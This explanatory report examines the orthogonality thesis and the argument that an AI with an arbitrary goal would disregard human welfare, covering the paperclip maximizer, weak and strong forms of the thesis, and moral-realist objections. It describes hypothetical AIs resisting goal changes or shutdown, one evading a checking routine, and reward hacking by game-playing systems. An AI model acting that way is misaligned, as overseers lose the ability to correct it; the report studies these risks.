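# The space of possible goals, and why most of them leave out human welfare

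## The claim, its terms and where it came from

AI alignment is the study of how to give artificial agents the goals that people intend them to have. One of the field's older arguments is that a capable agent could have almost any goal, and very few possible goals require that people exist and do well. If so, an AI whose goal nobody deliberately chose would probably disregard people, and if it were powerful enough, that would go badly for them. Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, founder of a Berkeley research nonprofit now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), developed most of the argument's present form between 2003 and 2013.

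In this report, an "agent" is roughly an AI system that has goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and that behaves in whatever way it believes will best achieve those goals (Tarsney, 2025, *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*). A capable agent does this well across many kinds of problem. MIRI's *Four Background Claims* (2015) calls this general ability "intelligence".

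The argument has four premises:

1. A capable agent can have almost any final goal, that is, it can want almost anything for its own sake.
2. Few possible goals require human welfare.
3. A powerful agent pursuing a goal that leaves people out would harm them.
4. The goal an AI ends up with is close to an arbitrary draw from the possible goals.

Premises 1 to 3 concern possible goals and what would follow if a powerful agent had one of them. Premise 4 concerns how AI systems get their goals, and the forecast depends on it. Someone who accepts the first three premises but rejects the fourth can describe what could go wrong but has no reason yet to expect it.

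Not everyone who worries about AI needs premise 4 in that form. Tarsney reconstructs the case from a different starting point, the claim that most final goals give an agent reason to seek power. He adds that intelligence guarantees no particular goal, and that nobody can be extremely confident, before deploying an agent, that training has removed its default tendencies. This is easier to defend than an arbitrary draw. It also buys less, since it makes a catastrophe hard to rule out without making one probable. (Tarsney is himself unsure how much weight the whole argument deserves.)

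"Some possible mind wants X" and "a mind that we build will probably want X" are different claims that are easy to confuse. A novel that repeats one word ninety thousand times is possible, but nobody expects to see one published, because novelists do not choose at random from all possible novels. The standard form of premise 1 is the "orthogonality thesis" in Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), which holds that almost any pairing of goal and intelligence is logically possible. Bostrom adds in a footnote that the thesis does not imply that anyone could easily give a superintelligent agent an arbitrary goal, or one that respects humans. He also makes a practical claim in the paper, that an AI whose only goal is to count the grains of sand on Boracay would be easier to create than one with human-like values. That may be true, but it depends on how the AI is created.

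The argument comes with a second claim, that possible goals differ enormously in how hard they are to achieve. Placing every molecule of a bridge exactly where a blueprint has it is far harder than keeping the bridge standing. This matters for premise 1 because "almost any goal" has to exclude goals that no agent could do anything about. Arbital's *Random utility function*, an entry on a reference site for which Yudkowsky wrote much of the AI material, explicitly excludes one such goal, which assigns an independent random value to every distinguishable outcome. No agent could work effectively towards that goal, so premise 1 does not cover it.

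Difficulty also affects premise 2, because "few" refers to a share of goals, and that share depends on which goals are counted. Suppose that ten goals in a thousand require human welfare, and that nine hundred of the thousand are excluded because they turn out to be hopeless. If all ten remain, their share rises from 1% to 10%, but if human welfare is itself hopeless to aim for, their share falls to zero.

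Critics also argue from difficulty. According to *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026), an AI set on removing every possible obstacle to its goal would have to account for hurricanes, rust, termites, software bugs and every human alive now or in the future, as well as the interactions among its own strategies, and no amount of computing could search them all. This is surely right about *every* obstacle, but an agent that only wants to do better than it otherwise would doesn't have to remove them all.

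### Three agents and a plot of land

A town has an empty plot and four possible uses for it. A housing officer wants the town's families to live well. A commuter wants somewhere to park. A digging machine intelligent enough to plan has the goal of extracting as much gravel as possible. The table gives each agent's score for each use, with invented figures.

| Use of the plot | Housing officer | Commuter | Gravel machine |
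|---|---|---|---|
| Homes | 1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Vegetable garden | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Car park | 0.2 | 1 | 0.01 |
| Gravel pit | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each column is a **utility function**, a rule that gives every possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. The machine's column is the tonnes of gravel each outcome yields, divided by 10,000. The pit yields 10,000 tonnes, the foundations of the homes 200, levelling the car park 100, and the garden none. Gravel is the machine's **final goal**, which means the machine pursues it for its own sake. The machine may also press the council for an access road, but only because the road would help it get gravel.

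A **target state** is the outcome, or set of outcomes, that satisfies a goal. The commuter's target state is only the car park. An officer who will accept any score of 0.6 or higher has a target state of two outcomes, homes and the garden.

The officer's goal is welfare-requiring, because she cannot get what she wants unless people exist and do well. The machine's goal is indifferent. The machine ranks homes above the garden because builders dig foundations, and it would do so even if nobody ever moved in.

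Many goals that people would object to are neither indifferent to human welfare nor dangerous. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) gives the example of a system that places slightly too much value on humans drinking green tea. That system is misaligned by the usual definitions, because its goal is undesirable, but it doesn't seem to threaten anyone. The same paper describes a more worrying case, "rapid swamping", in which an agent gives human disempowerment some negative weight but values something else so highly that feasible amounts of it outweigh the loss.

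The plot of land shows how swamping works. Suppose the housing officer keeps her scores but adds 0.001 for every tonne of gravel. Homes now score 1 + 0.2 = 1.2 and the pit scores 0 + 10 = 10, so she digs the pit even though she still cares about families. Her new goal is not strictly indifferent to human welfare, but it does not require it, because a big enough pit satisfies the goal very well. For premise 2, it therefore counts as a goal that leaves people out.

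Whether "few" is correct depends on how the possible goals are weighted. An agent could rank the four uses, without ties, in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 orders, and homes come first in six of them. If every order gets the same weight, that is a quarter of the possible goals. If each order is weighted by how many residents hold it, the share might be nine tenths. A rule for assigning these weights is a **measure over goals**, and nobody can say what "most" goals are like without one. Tarsney wants a measure that expresses ignorance. One requirement is that swapping the utilities of any two outcomes should not change the probability of the assignment. Weighting the 24 orders equally is a small example of this, but it is hard to determine whether it is the right measure for the argument.

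### The paperclip maximizer

The gravel machine is a variant of the paperclip maximizer, the stock example of a machine with an indifferent goal. Yudkowsky mentioned the paperclip maximizer on the Extropians mailing list in March 2003. The same year, Bostrom (2003) used it in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* to make the point that artificial intellects need not have human motives. He wrote that a superintelligence could have a completely arbitrary sole goal, such as making as many paperclips as possible. Later in the paper, he describes a well-meaning team of programmers who make a big mistake and build such a machine, which turns first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories.

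The exact definition comes from Yudkowsky, in *Paperclip maximizer*: the agent's utility is linear in the number of paperclips times the number of seconds that each one lasts, over the lifetime of the universe. In symbols,

$$U = \sum_i t_i,$$

where $t_i$ is the number of seconds for which paperclip $i$ exists. Ten paperclips that last a second each count for as much as one that lasts ten seconds. The agent takes whichever action it expects to make $U$ largest.

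The formula gives people no positive or negative value, so the agent does not aim to hurt anyone, but people are made of atoms that it could use. Yudkowsky called leaving a person alive an opportunity cost, equal to the paperclips the machine could have made from that person, in a summary to which the economist Bryan Caplan replied at Econlib (2016). Caplan agreed that AIs are not "automatically nice" and found the other statements of the orthogonality thesis too full of jargon to judge. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives the broadest version of the worry, which is that almost any goal could cause a catastrophe through the means an agent adopts to reach it. This is premise 3 with hardly any restriction on the goal, and it needs a good deal of argument.

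Paperclips are only an example. Arbital's *Paperclip maximizer* uses the word for any configuration of matter that people would find worthless even from a very cosmopolitan point of view, meaning one open to strange kinds of value. *Squiggle maximizer (formerly paperclip maximizer)*, an entry on LessWrong, the discussion site where much of this debate took place, says paperclips were chosen because anyone was unlikely to build such a machine and because they carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars.

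Many readers still misread the example as being about a machine instructed to make paperclips, and so about humans specifying the wrong goal, which the field calls a failure of "outer alignment". Yudkowsky has since said that he meant a failure of "inner alignment", in which humans specify one goal and the AI's internal processes settle on another that looks arbitrary to the humans. The entry's new name, which refers to molecular squiggles instead of paperclips, fits that meaning better, since nobody would ask for squiggles. The difference matters a lot for premise 4, because a badly worded order is at least about something its author wanted, whereas an inner failure comes much closer to an arbitrary draw from the space of possible goals.

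### From a map of minds to a random goal

Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, traces the idea of a space of possible minds back to a 1984 paper by Aaron Sloman, who wanted an interdisciplinary description of the space's structure and was not issuing a warning. Yudkowsky, too, was optimistic before he became a pessimist. In a December 1998 exchange with Bostrom, preserved in a mailing-list post (Yudkowsky, 1998), he expected superintelligences to follow whatever reasoning is objectively moral. Bostrom was "not at all certain" that superintelligence implies morality, noting that some very intelligent humans are also very wicked.

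Yudkowsky changed his mind, and his 2008 essay *The Design Space of Minds-in-General* made the map of minds familiar. On his map, all humans fit into one tiny dot, because members of a sexually reproducing species cannot differ very much from one another. An ellipse around the dot contains minds smarter than ours that we would still recognize as people. A wider volume around the ellipse contains whatever such people might grow into, and all other possible minds lie outside it. In his view, "artificial intelligence" covers nearly the whole map, so the term is about as informative as a word for everything that is not a duck. Any two AI designs might have less in common than a human and a petunia, which share some very old molecular machinery.

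Yudkowsky considers only minds whose makeup fits into a trillion bits. A trillion bits allow $2^{1{,}000{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ combinations, a number with about 301 billion decimal digits. By his reasoning, any claim that all minds do something therefore has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, and any claim that at least one mind does it has as many chances to be true. (These chances are not independent, and a claim such as "every working mind uses energy" is true in every case.) He concludes that we should resist saying that all minds do something, or that none do.

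That argument is almost entirely about what *some* possible mind is like. It supports premise 1 but doesn't estimate which minds anyone will build. It also weakens the case for sweeping pessimism, since the claim "every AI would disregard people" has just as many chances to be false. Arbital's *Mind design space is wide*, a later restatement, uses only a billion binary design choices and adds that if most designs have some property we dislike, we may still be able to find one that lacks it.

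The essay also counts mind designs, and a vast number of designs does not by itself imply a vast number of goals, let alone that only a tiny share of those goals require human welfare. Yampolskiy, for example, proves that there are infinitely many possible minds by taking a mind whose favourite number is N, copying it with N + 1 as the favourite, and repeating this forever. Every mind in that series could have the same final goal.

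MIRI's *Five theses, two lemmas, and a couple of strategic implications* (2013) makes the step from minds to goals explicit. Premise 1 corresponds to its orthogonality thesis, that the space of minds has room for agents with almost any preferences (including, MIRI notes, an AI that does love you). Premise 2 corresponds to the "complexity of value" thesis, that even an idealized version of human preferences takes a long program to describe. A superintelligence with a randomly generated utility function would therefore do nothing we see as worthwhile with the galaxy, since it would be unlikely to hit by accident on wanting a diverse civilization of sentient beings who lead interesting lives. Premise 3 corresponds to the thesis of convergent instrumental goals, that most final goals call for matter and energy. The other two theses are that a smart AI would rapidly improve itself, which accounts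 for its power, and that a goal which gets human values nearly right can still lose almost everything of value.

None of the five is premise 4. The sentence about the galaxy describes the result of a random draw, and MIRI did not claim that real AI projects make such a draw. Instead of premise 4, the 2013 statement makes an engineering claim that programmers could build an AI with a good goal system, but only with a lot of extra work and cleverness, and that less careful projects would have the advantage. This claim assumed that the AI would have a goal system for programmers to get right. Today's leading AI systems get their dispositions largely from training, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to these systems in their 2025 book.

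## Whether a capable agent can have any goal at all

Premise 1 is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, which holds that almost any degree of intelligence "could in principle be combined with more or less any final goal". By "intelligence" he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He pictures intelligence and goals as "orthogonal axes", at right angles to each other on a graph, with a possible agent at nearly every point. He says "in principle" because such an agent may be very hard to build.

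"More or less" leaves room for exceptions. Bostrom notes that a very unintelligent system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and that a mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. His colleague Stuart Armstrong concedes in the draft of *General purpose intelligence* (Armstrong 2013) that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent cannot function intelligently if its goal takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or if it needs five years each time it checks the goal. Armstrong therefore defends a restricted thesis, that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that is of feasible complexity and does not refer to the agent's own intelligence.

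### The weak form and the strong form

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky uses a thought experiment to separate two claims. Aliens credibly offer people a million dollars of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special intellectual difficulty with this. They would estimate how many paperclips each plan would produce and look for a plan that produces many. They would also harvest food, since starving people make few paperclips.

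So making paperclips is a tractable goal, meaning that an agent can feasibly find and carry out actions that achieve it. The weak form of the thesis is that for any tractable goal, some possible agent pursues that goal for its own sake. The strong form adds that this agent need not be twisted, inefficient or especially complicated, because it only faces the same problem as the people whom the aliens pay.

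The difference is easier to see in symbols. Let $D(U)$ be the difficulty of finding actions that score highly on a utility function $U$, and let $E(U)$ be any extra difficulty that comes from wanting $U$ for its own sake. The total difficulty for the agent is

$$C(U) = D(U) + E(U).$$

The weak form requires only that $E(U)$ is not prohibitive for at least one possible design. The strong form is that $E(U)$ can be zero for every tractable $U$.

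Yudkowsky includes in $E(U)$ any special difficulty an agent has in keeping its goal or in building successors that share it. This means the strong form could turn out to be false. Suppose a paperclip maximizer could keep its goal only by never noticing how pointless paperclips are, and this blind spot limited its intelligence. A superintelligence that made paperclips for pay would not have this blind spot and could be far more capable. The strong form would then be false, though the weak form could still be true.

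Both forms also apply to kind goals. Yudkowsky concludes that people could build a nice AI, but could also fail and get one that will not decide to be nice anyway.

A person paid by the aliens to make paperclips still has human curiosity, human habits of attention and human reasons for wanting the money. A mind with none of these might be less capable. Yudkowsky replies that, in the case of curiosity, an agent doesn't need to enjoy research as long as it understands as well as we do why research will be useful later. That seems right for research with a foreseeable use, and an agent could also know that aimless exploration is often useful. But the thought experiment can't settle whether such understanding could replace everything that human motives contribute to human thinking.

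### Facts, motives and loyalty to a goal

One argument for the thesis comes from the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who observed that writers on morality move without explanation from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be. Yudkowsky needs only the weaker point that we can answer some questions without judging what is better. For example, we can find out whether it is sunny by looking out of the window, but to conclude that we ought to go outside, we also need a view such as "it is better to be warm than cold".

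An agent could choose all its actions by answering factual questions, such as how many paperclips a plan would produce and which plan would produce a great many. If it took a person apart for their atoms, it would not be disagreeing with us about the value of human life, because it would never have considered the matter. The orthogonality thesis therefore does not imply moral relativism. Even if there is an objectively correct morality, we could learn nothing about it by watching a machine that does not compute it.

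Bostrom draws on another of Hume's ideas, that beliefs alone cannot motivate action and some desire is always necessary. If so, no discovery could by itself give an agent a new goal. Philosophers still dispute Hume's idea, but Bostrom says his thesis doesn't depend on it. Even if beliefs can motivate action, an agent's standing desires might be strong enough to override them, high intelligence might not bring the motivating beliefs with it, or a mind might be so alien that it has nothing like beliefs and desires. Any of these three possibilities would be enough to preserve the weak form of the thesis. The first is less helpful to the strong form, since an agent that has to keep overriding one of its own motives may well be less efficient.

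Another argument is that an agent would not outgrow an odd goal. Yudkowsky imagines offering Gandhi a pill that would make him want to murder people. Gandhi refuses because he is against murder now and expects that taking the pill would lead to murders. Similarly, a paperclip maximizer would decline to rewrite itself to promote welfare, because its future self would then make fewer paperclips.

Agents keep their final goals only by default. Bostrom lists several situations in which an agent might deliberately change them, for example to become a partner that others can trust, or because part of its utility function takes more resources to store than it is worth. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) develops the case of trust. In its example, a paperclip maximizer of human-level intelligence expects its programmers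 to switch it off. They wouldn't believe a promise to look after them, since the machine would have no reason to keep it later. So the machine rewrites its utility function to give the programmers' wishes the same weight as paperclips, and makes its code easier to read so that they can check, because it expects to produce more paperclips that way. In a fierce competition among many evenly matched AIs, the survivors might all end up with nearly the same goals, the ones best for bargaining.

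Miller and colleagues argue against the claim that almost any goal can go with almost any level of intelligence in *every* environment. They do not claim to refute the weak form, and they accept that an AI far more powerful than its neighbours would have no need to bargain. Their story also weakens Yudkowsky's strong form less than it may seem to. If the aliens offered someone a galaxy for each paperclip, the neighbours would distrust that person too, so the trouble comes partly from pursuing paperclips for any reason, not just from wanting them for their own sake.

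According to Yudkowsky, who cautions that he may be misquoting him, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano sees a significant probability that only some tractable goals can remain stable when a powerful, realistic AI reflects on itself. For example, it might be possible to supervise an AI's retraining of itself only if the goal is about the AI's own sense data. That would refute the strong form, but it would not be good news, because the unstable goals might include the human-friendly ones.

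### Agents with a free slot for the goal

The most direct way to prove that agents with arbitrary goals are possible is to specify such an agent. Armstrong appeals to AIXI, a mathematical ideal of an agent with unlimited computing power, which considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. But AIXI can maximize only a signal that arrives through its senses, and making it pursue a goal in the outside world would require major rewriting. Armstrong's draft said that AIXI works with any utility function, and he accepted the correction when a commenter pointed out this limitation. Yudkowsky makes the same point about a computable variant of AIXI, which nobody could easily adapt to want large diamonds to exist.

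Other specifications also allow any choice of utility function, including some for agents that can reason about and modify themselves. They are very far from practical. According to Yudkowsky, the most recent ones in early 2017 needed computing time that grew roughly doubly exponentially with the size of the propositions the agent considers. With a base of two, a proposition of size 10 would take $2^{2^{10}} = 2^{1024}$ steps, a number with 309 digits. Yudkowsky argues that anyone who expects all real AIs to value sapient life must believe that researchers can make such designs efficient for that goal but not for making paperclips. No known result suggests this. However, a design that could never run is weak evidence about machines that can, and the strong form concerns whether efficiency depends on the goal.

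Armstrong tries to get from ideal agents to real ones by asking what someone who denies the thesis has to accept. The denier must hold that for some goal G, no efficient algorithm with goal G can exist in the real world. Several further claims follow from this:

- A being with goal G and unlimited intelligence, time and resources would fail if it tried to design such an algorithm.
- A human society that badly wanted to design one would fail even with a million years and enormous knowledge of AI.
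- No pattern of rewards could train an efficient agent to follow G, and no evolutionary pressure could produce one.
- A well-resourced society that was highly motivated to achieve G could not do so, if we regard the society itself as the algorithm.

Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong, and I agree that they are strong as claims about what is impossible. The last is the least convincing because it repeats the alien payment example. A society can work towards G for the money even if nothing in it wants G for its own sake.

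He has an ingenious way of closing that gap. A person with a gun to their head will put great effort into almost any task without becoming less intelligent. Now put the threatened person and the gunman into one machine. The "gunman" can be a simple routine that measures progress towards G and punishes the rest of the system if there isn't enough. The machine as a whole then pursues G, at least for any G that a simple routine can check. (If the clever part finds a way to disarm the routine, the arrangement fails, which is why the argument works better for human-level AIs than for superintelligent ones.)

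For superintelligent AIs, Armstrong distinguishes "incompleteness", the claim that no superintelligence people could build would have certain goals, from "convergence", the claim that all of them would end up with one of a few goals. He considers convergence very unlikely. Designers who wanted an AI with goal G and suspected that it would drift towards another goal would do everything they could to prevent it, and convergence requires that they fail for nearly every G. He also quotes an online commentator who asked how good at chess a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. Armstrong admits that his argument is weaker against incompleteness, which would contradict the thesis if many goals were unreachable.

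### Whether a clear mind would be moved by what is good

Many people expect a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out what is right and do it. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, describe this as an unspoken assumption about AI. Its serious version relies on moral realism, the view that there are objective moral truths. If there are, a mind vastly better than ours at mathematics and science should be better at finding them too. Some preferences also look like mistakes. Bostrom borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pleasures and pains in the normal way, except that he doesn't care about pain on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a pinprick next Wednesday. This man seems to misjudge his situation, and a realist can say the same about an agent that prefers paperclips to people.

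Bostrom answers that the man may be irrational but could still be excellent at planning, and that planning skill is what matters for predicting what a powerful system will do. Yudkowsky adds that if a machine can build Dyson spheres (structures that surround a star to collect its energy), whether we call it intelligent makes no practical difference.

The realist also needs more than the existence of moral truths. The mathematician Olle Häggström lists three requirements in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021). Objective moral truths must exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent must be able to learn them, and knowing them must compel the agent to act on them. He calls the combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order", and says that if all three hold, most of his case for the orthogonality thesis fails. Even then, people might not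 be safe, because the true morality might favour replacing them with something that experiences more pleasure per kilogram.

Probably only a minority of specialists in metaethics accept both moral realism and moral internalism, the view that a sincere moral judgement necessarily brings some motivation. Dung, in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, cites a 2020 survey of philosophers in which about 65% of these specialists accepted or leaned towards realism, and about 41% accepted or leaned towards internalism. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both (0.65 × 0.41). The true figure is probably lower, since Dung thinks that realists are more likely than others to reject internalism. Many internalists also hold only a weaker view, on which moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and other motives can defeat this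 motivation.

Dung grants the strongest version of internalism and argues that it still offers no comfort about superintelligence. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics and feel no inclination to behave well. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist, but deny that the professor's "I ought to" expresses a genuine moral judgement. Likewise, if a superintelligence said that killing is wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips, internalism would imply that it had not sincerely judged killing to be wrong.

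This answers internalism as a claim about what counts as a moral judgement. A realist could make a bolder claim, that seeing a moral truth changes what a mind wants. That would refute the weak form only if it held for every possible capable mind, which is very hard to believe. The strong form is easier to refute, because it would fail if being unmoved by the good made an agent even slightly less capable.

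A commenter on Armstrong's draft suggested one way that capability might limit an agent's goals. An AI that wants to improve itself beyond a certain point may need "philosophical ability", a talent for confusing problems that nobody can easily formalize. The same talent might lead it to reject arbitrary goals and settle on one in particular. Armstrong replied that he could not rule this out, but that nobody knows enough to call it likely. The commenter thought "very unlikely" was still too strong, which seems fair given how little anyone knows about philosophical ability.

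Dung discusses a related argument by the philosopher Peter Railton, who cites evidence such as the cognitive deficits of psychopaths. Railton suggests that learning to respond properly to evidence and learning to respond properly to moral considerations depend on each other, so removing the second might damage the first. Dung answers that a superintelligence could understand morality better than anyone and still have neither the desire to act on it nor a reason to acquire that desire. In Dung's example, someone who wants their football team to win has a reason not to change that goal, because they might then join the other side. This is a good reply if Railton means moral understanding, but "responding" to moral considerations might include being moved by them. Railton's hypothesis would then threaten the strong form, although he does not claim that an immoral superintelligence is impossible.

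### Two meanings of intelligence

The standard argument for existential risk from AI combines the claim that a superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control with the orthogonality thesis, which says that intelligence can go with any goal. In *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, Müller and Cannon (2021) object that these two premises use different notions of intelligence. The first relies on general intelligence, imagined as a mind like ours but better at everything. The second relies on instrumental intelligence, the ability to find ways to reach a given goal. Müller and Cannon think that each premise is true in its own sense, but that the conclusion doesn't follow because the two senses differ.

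Müller and Cannon doubt that the thesis is true of general intelligence, because general intelligence would include the ability to reflect on goals. They see four ways to defend the thesis. Intelligent agents might be unable to reflect on their goals, or able but never do it, or do it but never revise the goals, or revise them but not act on the revision. They say each of these conflicts with the fact that people sometimes reflect on their goals, change them and act accordingly. For example, someone who had grown up wanting only to count grains of sand could reconsider that goal and give it up.

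Häggström rejects the first and last of these defences. He argues that a superintelligence can reflect, because it can do whatever people can do, and that an AI's goal is whatever the AI acts to achieve. He leaves open how often it would reflect on its final goal. His case depends on whether reflection would lead it to revise that goal. An agent needs a standard to compare two goals, and until it changes its goal, that standard is its current goal. A paperclip maximizer that considers preserving ecosystems instead will judge each option by how many paperclips it leads to.

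A capable agent sometimes has reason to change its goal. In one of Häggström's examples, a stronger AI captures the paperclip maximizer and orders it to adopt ecosystem preservation as its goal. If it refuses, its captor will destroy it and every paperclip in reach. If it obeys, its captor will build and maintain a heap of $10^{17}$ paperclips the size of Mount Kebnekaise, Sweden's highest mountain. The maximizer calculates that obeying will lead to more paperclips, so it changes its goal. Since all of this reasoning serves the original goal, Häggström concludes that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. He can hardly think of any kind of intelligence that isn't instrumental.

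When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked why the machine couldn't recognize a worthier goal and switch, Häggström replied that a machine that would switch was never a paperclip maximizer. Häggström himself points out that this reply assumes part of what he is defending, namely that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

Even so, the observation that people revise their goals counts for little against the weak form, which requires only that some other possible intelligent mind doesn't. Müller and Cannon would have a case against the strong form if they could show that an agent becomes less capable if it reflects on its goals without revising them. They call for "very substantial new arguments" from defenders of the thesis, but they don't say what ability such an agent would lose.

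### Whether intelligence already contains values

The newest objection comes from *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026), in which Francis Heylighen of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel argues that separating intelligence from values is convenient for mathematics but otherwise unrealistic. In living things, the two evolved together. An animal that spits out a bitter berry is making a valuation (this is bad) and a prediction (this will make me ill) at once. Heylighen describes values as filters that determine what is relevant. An animal's vision, for example, picks out dangers and opportunities and largely ignores the background.

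A mind without such filters would face what Heylighen calls the frame problem, the impossibility of examining every sequence of events that might matter. Chess, with about 30 possible moves per turn and about 60 turns, has $30^{60}$, or roughly $4 \times 10^{88}$, possible sequences. In the real world the number is unlimited, so an agent that judged everything by a single utility function could not work out what to do. Large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, avoid this problem because they learn what is plausible from human writing, and they absorb human values along with it. Heylighen puts the probability at zero that such a model, if asked for a system that maximizes paperclip production, would propose human flesh as a raw material.

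Heylighen is surely right that no agent can examine everything and that every capable agent needs filters, but it doesn't follow that the filters have to include concern for people. In chess, his own example, programs that beat every human do not search $30^{60}$ sequences of moves. They estimate which positions are promising, and all those estimates serve the single goal of winning. Chess is a closed world, so the example leaves open how rich the filters would have to be outside it. A paperclip maker would need to know which alloys bend and which suppliers are late, but Heylighen gives no reason why it would also need to care whether the suppliers are happy. His objection also applies to kind goals, because if no agent can work with a single explicit utility function, no agent can work with one for human welfare.

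Heylighen's remarks on language models concern one way of making an intelligent system, so they bear mainly on premise 4. Even in these models, knowledge and values are partly separate. He says the models need built-in guardrails because users may ask how to make a bomb. The guardrails would be unnecessary if any model able to answer such a request were also disposed to refuse it.

Dung thinks current AI research supports the thesis, though tentatively. In reinforcement learning, which most leading systems undergo in some form, developers choose a reward function and the system learns to score highly on it. Within limits (the reward must not come too rarely, for instance), a system can become excellent at maximizing almost any reward, even a meaningless one. Some game-playing systems have learned to move in circles forever because it earned points. Dung leaves open whether such a wide range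 of rewards could also produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. If only a few kinds of reward can do that, then general ability would limit an agent's goals, which would count against the strong form of the thesis.

### Possible and equally likely

The weak form is very probably true, since refuting it would require proving that some tractable goal is impossible for a capable mind of any design. The strong form is plausible but unproven. Neither is a claim about how often capable agents will have a particular goal.

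The name "orthogonality thesis" makes it easy to mistake a claim about which goals are possible for one about which are likely. In statistics, "orthogonal" often means "uncorrelated", and a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other suggests evenly scattered points. Someone can then defend the modest claim that an AI with a terrible goal is possible, and go on to talk as if intelligence and goals were uncorrelated and every goal were equally likely.

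A lock with a four-digit code can be set to any of 10,000 codes. It works equally well with each of them, and none is harder to set than any other. By analogy, both forms of the thesis are true of locks. But if half of all owners use a birthday, written as day and month, then 366 codes, less than 4% of the total, account for at least half of the locks. If people who buy better locks also choose more obscure codes, a lock's quality is even evidence about its code.

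Nearly all developers want a system that doesn't harm people, and if such a system is about as easy to build as any other, most capable systems will be harmless. If imitating human minds is the easiest route to intelligence, human-like motives may come with it. A commenter on the Alignment Forum post *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* argues that the thesis is obviously true in principle but that its practical version is obviously false, because some pairings of intelligence and goal are much easier for people to build. This doesn't guarantee safety, since the easy pairings could be bad ones. Bostrom, for example, remarks that a sand-counting AI would be easier to create than one with human-like values.

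Bostrom suggests that, even if the thesis is true, we could predict an AI's goals from what its designers want, if they are competent enough to build it in, or from a human brain, if the AI copies one. Armstrong describes a "Bayesian" version of the thesis, which says that, as far as we can tell, AIs might have more or less any goal. This version holds only while nobody knows how people will build them, and he expected it to have "pretty much collapsed" by the eve of the first real AIs. By then, he thought, the likely outcomes would be the goals the designers wanted or particular ways of getting them wrong, and which of these to expect would depend on how the designers went about it.

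## Why some goals are far harder to achieve than others

The orthogonality thesis covers only tractable goals. Yudkowsky sums up its strong form by writing that goal-directed agents are "as tractable as their goals", so what an agent can get done depends heavily on what it wants. A goal can be difficult for four quite different reasons:

- It may contradict itself. No outcome makes the number of apples on a table both even and odd.
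- It may defeat computation. A suitable outcome exists, but no agent can work out which actions lead to it.
- It may defeat physical control. The agent can describe the outcome it wants, but can't bring matter into that state or keep it there.
- It may only cost a lot, like building a thousand towers.

More intelligence only helps an agent with a contradictory goal notice the contradiction sooner. Every outcome fails equally, so the agent has no reason to prefer one action to another. Armstrong's draft of *General purpose intelligence* has a subtler example, an agent that wants to prove the Gödel statement of a more intelligent version of itself. A Gödel statement is a true sentence that a particular formal system cannot prove. If the agent's reasoning amounts to a formal system of this kind, the sentence it has to prove changes every time it improves itself.

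### How small a target is

Yudkowsky proposed a way to measure how small a target an agent can hit in *Measuring Optimization Power* (2008). Count the outcomes that the agent likes at least as much as the one it achieved, divide by the number of all possible outcomes, and turn the fraction into bits. The **optimization power** behind an outcome $x$ is

$$\text{OP}(x) = -\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes at least as good as } x}{\text{number of all outcomes}}.$$

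On the town's empty plot, the housing officer prefers homes to a garden, a garden to a car park and a car park to a gravel pit. If she gets the homes, only one of the four outcomes is at least as good, so her optimization power is $-\log_2(1/4) = 2$ bits. The garden would be worth 1 bit, and the pit 0 bits, since all four outcomes are at least as good as the pit. Each further bit halves the share of outcomes that are at least as good as the one achieved. For an agent that exerts 20 bits, that share is about one in a million.

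The calculation treats the four uses as equally likely if the officer does nothing. If there was a 90% chance that the council would have built homes anyway, getting homes takes only $-\log_2 0.9 = 0.15$ bits. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023) therefore replaces the simple count with default probabilities. A commenter on that post objects that finding the right defaults is most of the problem, because anyone who knows them already knows which tasks are easy or hard.

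The same commenter imagines two buttons, one that brings about the best possible world and one that produces a taco. Pressing the first takes far more bits by Yudkowsky's measure, although both are equally easy to press. The measure also ignores effort. Another commenter, responding to Yudkowsky's earlier essay *Optimization*, pointed out that trying everything is usually the best method if time and resources don't matter. In the essay, Yudkowsky suggests dividing optimization power by the resources used, and he describes intelligence as efficient optimization.

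A number of bits therefore describes the size of a target. The difficulty of hitting the target also depends on the means available, and can differ enormously between two targets of the same size.

### Goals that defeat computation

Yudkowsky's example of an exceptionally intractable goal is to make the SHA-512 hash of the quantum state of the universe, written out in digital form, equal 0 as often as possible. SHA-512 is a standard function that turns a file into a string of 512 bits. Changing one character of the file changes the whole string in a way that looks random. Nobody knows how to steer the output towards a chosen value, so the known approach is to keep trying inputs. Each has a 1 in $2^{512}$ chance of giving all zeros, so the expected number of trials is $2^{512}$, or about $1.3 \times 10^{154}$.

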